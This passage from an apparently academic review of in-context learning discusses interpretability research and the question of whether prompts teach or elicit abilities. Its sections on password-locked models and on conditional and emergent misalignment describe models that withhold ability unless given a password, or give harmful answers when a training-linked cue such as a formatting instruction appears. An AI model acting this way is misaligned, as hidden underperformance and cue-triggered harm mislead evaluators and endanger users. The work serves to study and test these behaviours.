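By the definition used here, the learning account is true of the small networks, because they acquired from the prompt a mapping they did not have before. We can estimate how much information they took from it. Specifying a random coefficient with a squared error of D takes at least ½ log₂(1/D) bits. With D = 0.0006, that is about 5.4 bits, or 107 bits for all 20 coefficients. The weights can't have contained that information, because Garg and colleagues drew the coefficients after training.

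A supporter of the elicitation account can still call the method for finding coefficients a latent ability. That makes the account compatible with learning, but it doesn't show that the mapping was in the weights. A student who learns French vocabulary also uses a memory that she already had, and we would still say that she had learned some French.

The cipher is a weaker case. The model had to choose one change out of 12, which takes less than four bits of information, and it could have used what it knew about arithmetic to choose. It copied the rest of the program. The result was a working function that neither the prompt nor the weights contained alone, in a language almost certainly absent from the model's training, but it would be misleading to call this learning to program.

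If recombination counts as learning, such learning could extend to much of school mathematics, which often combines familiar operations in new ways. Solving 3x + 5 = 20, for example, means subtracting 5 and dividing by 3, and LittleLearner's training covered both operations. If the model had seen worked examples of such equations and still failed to solve new ones, that would be a serious problem for the learning account, at least for models of its size. We can't draw that conclusion because it is unclear which examples accompanied the harder questions.

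An invented operation would make a better test. Researchers could define a ★ b as 2a + b, give LittleLearner between 3 and 50 solved cases, such as 2 ★ 5 = 9 and 4 ★ 3 = 11, and ask it to solve new ones. The rule is outside the primary-school curriculum but uses only arithmetic taught there. If the model learned the rule, its trouble with Grade 8 maths would probably come from the maths rather than from its use of examples. If it failed even with 50 examples, while a larger model with the same training succeeded, LittleLearner's size would be the better explanation.

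## Models with an ability tied to a cue in training

When solved problems did not help LittleLearner with harder maths, either the ability was missing or the examples failed to bring it out. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by training a model to show an ability or habit only after a particular cue, such as a password or the name of a website. They then know the ability is present and can measure how much of it other prompts recover.

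### Recovering a withheld ability

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) studied models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise answered like a much weaker model. The models' score with the password showed how much ability there was to recover. The researchers tried to recover this ability without the password, mainly by fine-tuning the models on good answers.

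On tasks with long answers, such as programming and maths problems, fine-tuning on a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the withheld performance. On MMLU, where the answer is one letter, it took a few hundred demonstrations. The training repeated a single demonstration at least 256 times, which is very different from putting one example in a prompt. But one solved problem cannot teach a model to program, however often training repeats it, so the ability must have already been in the weights, as the researchers knew it was. This supports drawing the same conclusion when a very short prompt greatly improves an ordinary model.

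Few-shot examples were less reliable. The MMLU prompts already included a correctly answered question, but the models still answered badly without the password. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that few-shot prompting is sometimes not enough. Their main measurements on code involve fine-tuning, so they do not show how much of the coding ability could have been recovered with few-shot examples. The researchers also consider these models a poor test of clever prompting, because they made no special effort to make the models resist it.

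The Bayesian model explains why the example on MMLU failed. During training, correct examples like it came before good answers when the password was present and before bad answers when it was absent, so the example gave no evidence about which kind of answer should follow. In ordinary text, correct answers tend to follow correct answers, so the same example would be informative.

A correct one-letter answer is also weaker evidence of a strong model than a working program is. Suppose a strong model gets 60% of multiple-choice questions right and a weak one 25%. The strong model is then 2.4 times as likely to give a correct letter. If the strong model solves half of a set of programming problems and the weak one solves 1%, the strong model is 50 times as likely to write a working program, so four or five correct letters provide about as much evidence as one program. This difference is too small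 to explain a gap between one demonstration and several hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that single letters are also easier to memorise, which would let a model fit the demonstrations without changing how it answers other questions.

Demonstrations in one subject usually restored performance in others, even when each subject had its own password. When a model had withheld abilities in both code and maths, demonstrations of one also helped with the other. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that correctness in general is more salient to the network than correctness in a single subject such as biology. In terms of the earlier sum over tasks and speakers, the training seems to have changed the speaker more than the task.

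The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the models performed better than Llama itself but worse than they did with the password, however many demonstrations the researchers used. Conditioning alone can explain why poor demonstrations limited the recovery, but not why the models outperformed Llama. Greenblatt and colleagues think Llama's mistakes were probably too hard to imitate fully.

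### Labelling text by its source

Unlike an arbitrary password, a website's name suggests what kind of person is writing and how reliable the text is. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out that web pages about Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, range from biographies to jokes about his surname. Ordinary training does not mark which kind each page is. Gao and colleagues therefore put the site's name before each page for the first 90% of training, then left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them.

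Their main model, which had 1.6 billion weights, averaged 56.7% on ten benchmarks with five examples in the prompt and no site name. A model trained on the same collection without site names averaged 55.7%. The researchers then invented a suitable site for each benchmark, such as "factquizmaster" for a test of elementary science, and added its name to the prompt. They did not try several names and keep the best. The names raised the main model's average to 57.2%, but the other model's to only 55.8%.

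This directly tests the conditioning account because a site name contains no solved case and no fact that answers the question. It changes only where the text appears to come from. If the names had helped just by describing the task, they should have helped both models, since both had learned English from the same kind of pages.

However, a gain of half a point is small, about 50 more correct answers over ten benchmarks with up to 1,000 questions each. If adding the names changed the result on 1,000 questions, chance alone would typically produce a net change of about 32 correct answers in either direction. Gao and colleagues also trained each model only once. They repeated the last tenth of the ordinary model's training three times and found that its average varied by about 0.1 points, but this doesn't include any variation from the first nine-tenths.

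Real site names had larger effects in a test without examples. The table compares 4chan, a message board known for offensive content, with Fact Monster, a trivia site. The last row gives the same model's accuracy with five solved examples and no site name.

| Prompt | Easy science | Hard science | Common sense | Elementary science facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
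| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |
| Five solved examples | 75.7% | 44.1% | 63.8% | 51.2% |

Fact Monster beat 4chan on all four tests, by 7.3 points on common sense. (The paper's introduction attributes a gain of about 6 points to the invented factquizmaster, but in the results it came from Fact Monster.) The drops with 4chan were between 0.6 and 2.9 points, and the smaller ones could easily be chance. On hard science and elementary science facts, the name of a trivia site worked about as well as five solved examples. This is easier to explain if both prompts mainly indicated what kind of text should follow than if the examples taught the model something.

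The label may also have helped by clarifying the task, since Fact Monster suggests quiz questions as well as reliable answers, and the model had no examples to follow. Two quiz sites with different reputations for accuracy would make a better comparison. The test left out the model trained without labels, so it does not show how much of the gain depended on labelled training.

Gao and colleagues found that even meaningless labels can improve training. When they replaced each site's name with a random string, the model scored the same 56.7% without a label at test time, so grouping pages by source was enough. But an invented site name in a prompt can help only by resembling names the model already knows, since no training page came from that site.

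Another model trained by Gao and colleagues shows how an ability can become tied to a cue by accident. Its training data included site names throughout, without the final unlabelled stretch. When tested without names, it scored 37.2% on common sense, compared with 64.8% for the model that had never seen labels. The five solved examples in the prompt did not make up for the missing name. Gao and colleagues give no score for this model with the names restored, so some of the ability may have been missing rather than hidden.

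### Ordinary text in place of a missing label

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, studied missing labels using artificial text generated by known rules. Five choices, each between two sets of rules, gave 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. They trained one network with a label identifying the grammar on half of its sequences and blanks in place of the label on the rest, and another with blanks on every sequence. Both networks then completed new, unlabelled sequences from the first few tokens. The table shows how often the whole sequence was grammatical.

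| Tokens in the prompt | Trained without labels | Trained with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 81.0% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 83.4% | 74.0% |
| 25 | 81.6% | 83.0% |
| 50 | 83.4% | 82.4% |

With five tokens, the network trained with labels appeared to have no ability. With ten, it showed most of the ability, and with 25 it matched the other network. The extra tokens were more text from the same grammar, not solved cases or instructions.

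Higuchi and colleagues explain this with a sum over the possible labels j, of the same form as the sum over concepts in the theory of Xie and colleagues:

P(y | x) = Σⱼ P(y | x, j) · P(j | x).

The factor P(y | x, j) is the network's forecast given the label, and P(j | x) is the probability it assigns to the label given the prompt. Training with labels makes the forecast easier to learn, but gives the network less practice at inferring a missing label. To check this, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read the label from the network's internal activity. For the network trained with labels, the classifiers did no better than chance after five tokens, but after 50 or 100 they did nearly as well as for the other network.

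At the fifth token, both networks predicted the next token equally well, which does not fit this explanation because a network that could not tell which grammar it was in should have done worse. Higuchi and colleagues report this discrepancy but do not resolve it. The result may mean that the failure has more to do with keeping a whole sequence consistent than with predicting the next token.

### When elicitation and conditioning are the same event

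The elicitation and conditioning accounts both correctly describe what happened when the prompt grew from five tokens to ten. The network could already write grammatical sequences, and the longer prompt brought that ability into use. The longer prompt also made a particular kind of text more probable, and the network continued text of that kind. An answer depends on both terms in the formula. The elicitation account is mainly about P(y | x, j), which determines how well the network can perform once it has identified the kind of text. The conditioning account is mainly about P(j | x), which determines whether it identifies that kind.

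A password also brings out a latent ability by making the model produce the kind of answer that followed the password in training, so elicitation and conditioning both describe its effect.

Greenblatt and colleagues' definitions also connect the accounts. Under these definitions, a model "exhibits" a capability if it gives good answers to typical questions, and "possesses" it if some reasonable prompt makes the model exhibit it. A reasonable prompt must not supply the capability itself. For translating French words, the prompt could ask the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary. Their example of a reasonable prompt is therefore a persona prompt, which is also the standard example of conditioning.

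The two accounts agree when the training text included competent work of a recognisable kind and the prompt points to that kind. They differ on flawed examples, such as the faulty code given to Codex, and on whether a model can do better than the text it imitates. Experiments with a cue for good answers can't settle either question if they only test whether the cue works.

### Behaviour that returns under related prompts

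A cue can control a habit as well as an ability. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Inoculation prompting tries to prevent this by explicitly asking for the bad behaviour in the prompts used during fine-tuning. The model then tends to behave badly only when such a prompt is present.

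Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, tested which prompts besides the training prompt bring back the trained behaviour. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice, with a prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. The 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the training prompt. Part of that increase could be the model following an instruction to be evil. But less direct prompts, including one describing the model as liking to give unusual tips, also raised the rate.

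To predict which prompts would do this, the researchers recorded the network's internal state h just before it began to answer. They compared this with the average state μ over the fine-tuning examples, using cosine similarity, which is highest when two vectors point in the same direction:

similarity = (h · μ) / (|h| |μ|).

They also tested a harmless behaviour by fine-tuning models on answers written entirely in capital letters, with a prompt asking for capitals, and then measuring how often the capitals returned under other prompts. The table shows how well each measure ranked the prompts by how strongly they brought the behaviour back, where 1 is a perfect ranking. The last column uses a separate model to compare the meaning of each prompt's text with that of the training prompt.

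| Behaviour | Model | Similarity of internal state | Similarity of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misaligned answers | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative figures probably reflect the choice of prompts. "Do not write in uppercase" resembles a request for capitals in wording and subject but asks for the opposite. An instruction to write like a town crier suggests shouting without mentioning capitals. The model's internal state better indicated which of these prompts resembled its training.

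These results are correlational, so they do not show that the internal state caused the behaviour to return, and they cover only two behaviours in one family of models. Kwon and colleagues also chose the layer of the network where the correlation was highest, which may make the internal measure look better than it is, although they describe the prompts used for that comparison as held out. Even so, the results suggest that a persona prompt might work without repeating any training text, by putting the network into a state similar to one that expert writing produced during training.

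### How much carries over to ordinary models

Even without a deliberate password, training can tie a model's behavior to a cue. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. By default, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate rose to 22.3%. The formatting instruction did not ask for anything harmful, but it resembled the insecure-code portion of the training data.

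The same thing happened when the good and bad examples were nearly identical in form. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish recipes, 20% of the total, contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Fine-tuning on real data may create many such links between a cue and a behavior, since the data usually come from sources that differ in both format and quality.

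Deliberate source labels are also used outside experiments. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a released model, describes putting a line before each training document that gives its type, language, subject area and source. Such labels may need to be specific. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that with detailed labels, a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched the performance that standard training reached after 100 billion, while broad labels did not noticeably speed up training. If models also learn to write better after specific labels than after broad ones, a phrase as general as "physics expert" may be a weak cue.

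Models trained without source labels can also respond to a source named in the prompt. When Gao and colleagues prompted their two models with only Wikipedia's web address, both generated less toxic text, though the effect was stronger in the model trained with labels. Web addresses appear in the text of ordinary pages, so a model can learn some of these associations without labels.

The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over to ordinary models. In the password experiments, one cue separated good answers from bad ones perfectly, while ordinary text contains many weak, overlapping cues. The vocabulary and layout of a physics question already suggest a fairly knowledgeable source, so leaving out the word "expert" is unlikely to hide most of a model's ability. Greenblatt and colleagues also warn that good answers may be less salient in ordinary models than in theirs, which were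 trained specifically to give good answers after the password. Even in a small artificial task, networks that had the password from the start of training needed two to four times as much data as networks that acquired the password later to recover the same performance.

Another difference is post-training, which Gao and colleagues did not study. Their last stretch of unlabelled training had already restored good performance without a site name. Post-training as an assistant could similarly leave little for an expert persona to add, which would fit the trials on exam questions.

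When a prompt fails to draw out an ability, brief fine-tuning can help testers tell whether the ability is hidden or absent. The evidence for a hidden ability is most convincing when fine-tuning on one or two demonstrations restores a complex skill. If a model needs hundreds of demonstrations, as the locked models did on MMLU, a tester who doesn't already know whether the model had the ability can't be sure whether the training uncovered it or taught it.

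## Measurements inside the network

Fine-tuning can reveal a hidden ability, but only by changing the weights. Researchers can also leave the weights unchanged and measure what the network computes as it processes a prompt. These measurements can help show whether examples bring existing information into use or only give the model something to copy, which is often hard to tell from the model's outputs alone.

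### Hidden states, probes and interventions

A transformer represents each token as a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each token separately. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the hidden state after layer l as

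hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + mₗ + Σⱼ aₗⱼ,

where mₗ is the perceptron's output and aₗⱼ is the output of head j. Because the outputs simply add up, researchers can remove or replace one of them and leave the rest in place.

A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers train to estimate a fact, such as whether a review is favourable, from a hidden state. In an intervention, researchers change part of the network's activity to see how the answer changes. Removing part of the activity is called ablation.

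A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the network uses it. The hidden states for a film review might reveal its length, for instance, even if length has no effect on the model's judgement of the review. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call such information inert. To show that a network uses some information, researchers have to change or erase it and find that the model's answer changes.

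### How induction heads copy

The best-known mechanism for using a prompt is a form of copying. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe pairs of attention heads in different layers that work together to complete repeated patterns. Suppose a prompt reads "violet lamp river violet". The pair works in three steps:

1. At "lamp", the head in the earlier layer looks at the token just before it and adds a marker to the hidden state of "lamp", showing that it came after "violet".
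2. At the second "violet", the head in the later layer, called the induction head, looks for a hidden state with that marker and finds "lamp".
3. The induction head copies "lamp" forward, which makes it more probable as the next token.

The words don't need to be related in meaning, so this works even on sequences unlike anything in training. A looser version that matches similar tokens as well as identical ones could copy the label of the most similar example in a few-shot prompt. Zhao, Fu and colleagues found that models tended to copy that label when they did not recognise the task.

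Olsson and colleagues argue that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not just in literal copying. However, the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) points out that the detailed explanation covers only transformers with two attention layers and leaves out the perceptrons. Much of the original evidence also came from measuring how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. A model can improve on that measure by reusing names and phrases from earlier text, without solving any task.

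### Moving a task from one prompt to another

Examples can help even when the answer appears nowhere in the prompt, which literal copying can't explain. After "hot: cold" and "tall: short", for instance, a model may correctly complete "early" with "late". Todd and colleagues looked for the part of the network's activity that encodes the task.

They began with prompts containing solved examples of one task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and averaged each head's output at the final token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the pairs no longer demonstrated the task. For each head a, they replaced its output on the shuffled prompt with its average from the correct prompts and measured

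effect of a = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, a replaced) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt).

"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" selects the ten of GPT-J's 448 attention heads with the largest average effect across tasks. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for that task. The paper tests the vector by adding it to the hidden state about a third of the way through the network. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and English-to-French translation.

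| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures count only the questions that each model answered correctly after ten ordinary examples. With the vector, GPT-J therefore answered 57.5% of those questions correctly, not 57.5% of all questions. On 34 further tasks, the vector gave 46.1% accuracy without examples for GPT-J and 74.2% for Llama 2 70B. Shuffled examples also helped considerably on their own, as random labels did in the experiments by Min and colleagues.

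The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When a sentence introduced a word and continued "can be understood as a synonym for", GPT-J gave an antonym 2.4% of the time without the antonym vector and 52.7% of the time with it. Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson independently reported a similar "task vector" in 2023, which they took from the hidden state at the end of a few-shot prompt instead of from selected heads.

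This is some of the best evidence for the elicitation account. An average over many prompts is very unlikely to contain the French translation of each new test word, so the translations must come from the weights. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it starts a computation that the remaining layers carry out. Todd and colleagues also found that the vectors often encode which words are possible answers, but this information alone is not enough to reproduce their effect.

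Ordinary text covers all six tasks thoroughly, so the experiment does not test whether a prompt can teach a new mapping. It also does not rule out conditioning, because a vector that makes GPT-J produce antonyms might represent either the task of reversing a word's meaning or the kind of text in which opposites appear side by side. For a task with one right answer, both interpretations predict the same behaviour.

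### Copying heads against task heads

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with the heads that carry function vectors in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion weights. They found the induction heads by giving each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50, and measuring how strongly each head attended to the token it would need to copy. They used the method of Todd and colleagues to find the function vector heads, then examined the top 2% of heads on each measure.

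In 7 of the 12 models, the two groups had no heads in common, and in the others the overlap was only 5% to 15%. But heads that scored high on one measure also tended to score fairly high on the other. Removing the best induction heads might therefore hurt performance only because some of them also encode the task.

To account for this, Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and removed function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads. They replaced each removed head's output with its average, then tested the models on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads lowered it greatly, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered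 about equally.

The comparison is slightly biased towards this result. The function-vector score measures how well a head restores right answers in few-shot prompts, while the induction score measures how well it copies random tokens, so the first unsurprisingly predicts few-shot accuracy better. Yin and Steinhardt chose and tested heads on different tasks, which avoids selecting heads that only suit the test tasks but doesn't remove this difference between the scores.

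Earlier work favoured induction heads because it used an older measure, which compares predictions early and late in a text. On that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in most of the models. Scores on the older and newer measures depend on different parts of the network, although the two had been treated as measuring the same ability.

Induction heads may still help function-vector heads develop. In the Pythia models, which were saved at many points during training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when induction heads appeared, well before function-vector heads did, so copying may be important early in training even if a finished model relies on it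 much less.

### Right answers that later layers replace

Copying does matter when the examples are wrong. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models up to 40 labelled examples in which all the texts in each class had the same wrong label. They used 14 classification datasets and corrected for any constant bias towards particular labels.

The study used the "logit lens" to follow the answer as it developed. This method applies the network's final readout step to the hidden state after an earlier layer, which gives the answer the model would produce if it stopped there. In early layers, accuracy was similar whether the examples were right or wrong. After a certain layer, accuracy kept rising with correct examples but fell with incorrect ones. In GPT-J, the two diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets.

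The next table shows GPT-J's average accuracy when the researchers switched off different parts of the network after layer 16 of 28.

| Parts switched off after layer 16 | Wrong examples | Correct examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Everything | 47.7% | 64.0% |
| Attention heads only | 47.6% | 64.5% |
| Perceptrons only | 38.0% | 65.8% |

Switching off the late attention heads restored about ten points of accuracy after wrong examples and lowered accuracy by only one point after correct ones. To find individual heads responsible for the lost accuracy, Halawi and colleagues then searched for "false induction heads", which attend mainly to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new text and copy those labels. Removing five heads, about 1% of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong examples by an average of 38.9% over the 14 datasets,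 with almost no effect on accuracy after correct examples.

Halawi and colleagues suggest that the model already has the right answer but imitates the wrong one. This is partly true of GPT-J. The full network was 28.1 points less accurate after wrong examples than after correct ones. Removing its late layers reduced that gap to 16.3 points, so more than half of it remained. Removing late layers had a smaller effect in other models when the researchers cut each network at one fixed layer. In GPT-NeoX, accuracy after wrong examples rose only from 45.2% to 46.1%, which is within the margin of error.

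The experiment shows that GPT-J imitated the prompt in the plain sense of repeating what was in it. When the tasks had more than two labels, the model increasingly chose the same wrong label that the examples used, so confusion can't explain its errors. But this doesn't show that it was imitating a careless author, because, as with the flipped labels, it may have learned the rule in the examples. In that case, the late heads were doing the task correctly as the examples defined it.

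Random labels offer no such rule, yet they still reduced accuracy in the later layers. After 40 examples, they had lowered GPT-J's accuracy about half as much as consistently wrong labels had. Some of the damage must therefore come from copying individual labels. The same method could be applied to Codex and its faulty code. If the middle layers favoured correct code and later layers replaced it with a bug like those in the examples, that would be strong evidence of imitation.

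### A map that the model does not use

The experiments on function vectors and false labels used tasks that the models had already learned in training. Lepori and colleagues tested whether a model can learn a new structure from a prompt and then use it. They assigned unrelated words to positions on a grid or line that the prompt did not describe, and generated the prompt's text by moving at random from one word to a neighbouring one. If a row of the grid is "city, lamp, wing, stone", part of the text might read "city lamp wing lamp wing stone".

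Earlier work by Core Francisco Park and colleagues had found that the hidden states of neighbouring words grow more alike as such a text goes on. One measure of this is normalised Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ Aᵤᵥ |hᵤ − hᵥ|² / Σ |hᵤ − hᵥ|²,

where the sums cover all pairs of words u and v, and Aᵤᵥ is 1 for neighbours and 0 for other pairs. A low value means that neighbouring words have similar hidden states, so the network has captured some of the layout.

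After the random walk, the prompt included up to ten examples of a rule, such as moving two steps in one direction, and asked the model to apply it to a new word. With the row above, "city" would lead to "wing". The open models, OLMo-2-13B and three versions of Gemma 3, mostly did badly. Their best scores were about 40%, on the 16-word grid. For a one-step rule on that grid, picking at random among the words that had appeared next to the given one would score 33%.

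The models could work out the rule well enough but had difficulty using a layout they had inferred themselves. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, accuracy was much higher, and some models exceeded 75% on the smaller grid. The hidden states of the same words also reflected the grid less clearly in the rule examples than in the random walk, as if the layout had not carried over from one part of the prompt to the other.

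Reasoning models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids, even after walks of 1,500 words. Both Gemini models tested scored close to 100% when given the coordinates. Lepori and colleagues conclude that models make little use of what they encode from such a prompt.

### Solved cases from other maps

Later the same year, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, improved performance on this task by placing complete solved cases before the question. Each case had its own random walk of 48 to 80 words, its own examples of the rule (two steps to the right), a question and the answer. The words were names of fruit, and each case placed them differently, so the answer to one case did not help with the next. But the cases showed how a walk, a rule and an answer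 were related.

The researchers tested the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen3 on five layouts, with 300 questions per layout and between 0 and 32 solved cases. They left out questions whose right answer appeared two places before or after the given word in the walk, because simple copying might solve them. Solved cases improved accuracy for every model and layout, although the gains levelled off. They helped even when they came from layouts of a different shape. Llama, Gemma and Ministral models gave similar results.

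A linear probe then tested whether the extra cases had given the models a better map. For most layouts, the probe W reduced each word's hidden state to a point z = Wᵀh in two dimensions. It then estimated the probability that words u and v are neighbours as

P(neighbours) = σ(β − |zᵤ − zᵥ|²),

where β is a fitted constant and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bayesian formula. Close points are therefore probable neighbours. The researchers scored the probe by how often it would rank a neighbouring pair above a pair that are not neighbours, which is 50% for guesswork.

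In layer 20 of the smallest Qwen3, the score on the 16-word grid was 77.9% with no solved cases in the prompt and 76.5% with 16. The examples did not improve the map, and if anything made it slightly worse, but they changed where the network stored it. In the last layer, on prompts with 16 solved cases, a probe trained on such prompts scored 74.0%, while a probe trained on prompts without solved cases scored 65.6%.

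Matsutani and colleagues also compared the two-dimensional planes the probes had found, on a scale from 0 for unrelated planes to 1 for identical ones. In the last layer, the overlap was 0.19 between 0 and 16 cases but 0.88 between 16 and 32, so most of the change came with the first 16 cases. The average hidden state moved almost at right angles to the original plane. This is weaker evidence of a special kind of movement, because a random direction in 2,560 dimensions would also lie at about 88 degrees to any given plane. They acknowledge this problem and also rely on the probes and the overlap.

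### Erasing the map

To find out whether the models used the map, Matsutani and colleagues erased it from the hidden states of the final question's walk. If Π is the projection onto the probe's plane and h̄ is the average hidden state of all the words, the erasure is

h ← h − Π(h − h̄).

This removes the differences between words within the plane where the probe had found the layout. Since the network holds traces of the layout elsewhere, they trained a new probe and repeated the process up to 20 times. As a control, they erased an equal number of random directions of the same size.

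The table shows results for the 16-word square grid, as typical percentage drops in the probability of the right answer. (Matsutani and colleagues report drops in log probability, and the conversion assumes natural logarithms.)

| Model | No cases, map erased | No cases, random erased | 16 cases, map erased | 16 cases, random erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.0% | 19.8% | 10.1% | 5.1% |
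| Qwen3-8B | 12.1% | 11.6% | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.3% | 9.7% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

Matsutani and colleagues compare the harm from erasing the map with that from erasing random directions. When the number of solved cases in the prompt rose from 0 to 16, erasing the map became more harmful relative to erasing random directions in all 15 combinations of model and layout, and the change was statistically significant in 12. They take this as evidence that solved cases make a model rely more on the map.

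The conclusion is plausible, but much of the change came from the control. Random erasure did less harm with 16 solved cases than with none in all 15 combinations, whereas erasing the map did more harm in only eight. The solved cases may have made the answers more resistant to damage in general, while leaving their dependence on the map about the same. But general resistance alone should also have made erasing the map much less harmful, and in most combinations that harm fell less than the harm from random erasure, or rose. Erasing the map was worse than random erasure in only one combination with no solved cases, and in nine with 16.

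The erasure was also far from complete. After 20 rounds, probes on layer 20 of the 4-billion-parameter model still identified neighbours about 68% of the time. The small drops in the table might therefore understate how much the models used the map.

Two other measurements are consistent with greater use but do not establish it, because neither involves an intervention. With solved cases, the fruit names in the rule examples reflected the grid more closely, a link that Lepori and colleagues had found to be weak. The network also paid relatively more attention to the random walk, and less to the rule examples, when producing its answer.

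### Guessing by elimination

A model can also do fairly well on this task without a map. On the 16-word grid, the rule examples and the question together name 13 words, and the rule excludes all of them as answers. A model that learned this pattern from the solved cases could guess among the remaining three and be right a third of the time.

Matsutani and colleagues checked for this by shuffling the words in the final question's walk, which destroys most of the information about the layout. The Qwen3 base models did almost as well as they had without the shuffling, so most of their improvement probably came from elimination, which has little to do with a map. Elimination does not explain all of it, because among answers that fell within the three remaining words, accuracy was still higher with solved cases than without, and higher than the one-third expected from guessing.

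The best evidence against elimination comes from three closed models: GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus. The researchers told them to reply with one word and no explanation, limited replies to 16 tokens, and set reasoning to its lowest level for Gemini and off for the others. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80% accuracy with 32 solved cases. Shuffling the final walk clearly lowered accuracy in these models, so they must have used the order of the words.

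The clearest sign of using the layout came from closed models, whose hidden states outside researchers cannot examine. The models that researchers could examine seem to have relied mostly on elimination. The obvious next step would be to test a large open model's behavior and examine its hidden states.

The disagreement with Lepori and colleagues is smaller than it appears, because their main test is the zero-shot case of the later test. They also tried adding solved cases, using three rounds with the same words in the same places, but accuracy remained poor. This version should have been easier because a model could reuse the map. But it also had only three examples of the rule per round, much longer walks, and different models, so it's hard to tell which difference mattered.

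Matsutani and colleagues report that solved cases also helped with coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI, choosing actions on websites, and predicting legal moves in the board game Othello. For ARC-AGI, completely correct solutions were too rare to compare, so they counted correct squares. Copying the input grid unchanged scores 51% by that measure on the first version of the test and 57% on the second. These results show that the benefit extends beyond fruit names, but they don't show that a hidden map produces it.

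### Learning and elicitation in the same prompt

The map experiments make it possible to separate two contributions that few-shot prompts usually combine. The random walk supplies information that cannot be in the weights, because the researchers assigned the words to positions at random. A complete map of a 16-word grid contains

log₂(16! / 8) ≈ 41 bits,

where dividing by 8 allows for rotations and reflections, which leave the same words next to each other. The probes recovered only part of that layout, but they did so well above chance. To that extent, the learning account is right about the walk.

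The solved cases contain no information about the final map, and the probes showed no improvement in the map. If the cases make the model use the map more, they draw out something it already has, as in the elicitation account, although that information came from earlier in the same prompt and not from training. The model might also learn a procedure from the cases, such as elimination, which would be a different kind of learning. The erasure experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because it measures how much the model relies on the map, not where it got its method for using the map.

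The conditioning account predicts the same result, because another correct solution is the natural continuation of a run of correctly solved puzzles, and the network can only produce one by working it out. Examples with wrong answers would be more informative. Matsutani and colleagues found that random answers in the rule examples greatly reduced the benefit, but this doesn't favour imitation, because a model that learned from those examples would also do worse.

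### Looking for personas in the hidden state

None of these experiments compared one role with another, but the same methods can also be applied to characters. A persona vector is a direction in the hidden state that corresponds to a character trait, and an assistant axis is a direction between a post-trained model's usual character and other roles. If a role prompt shifted the hidden state along such a direction, it would have changed more than the wording of the request.

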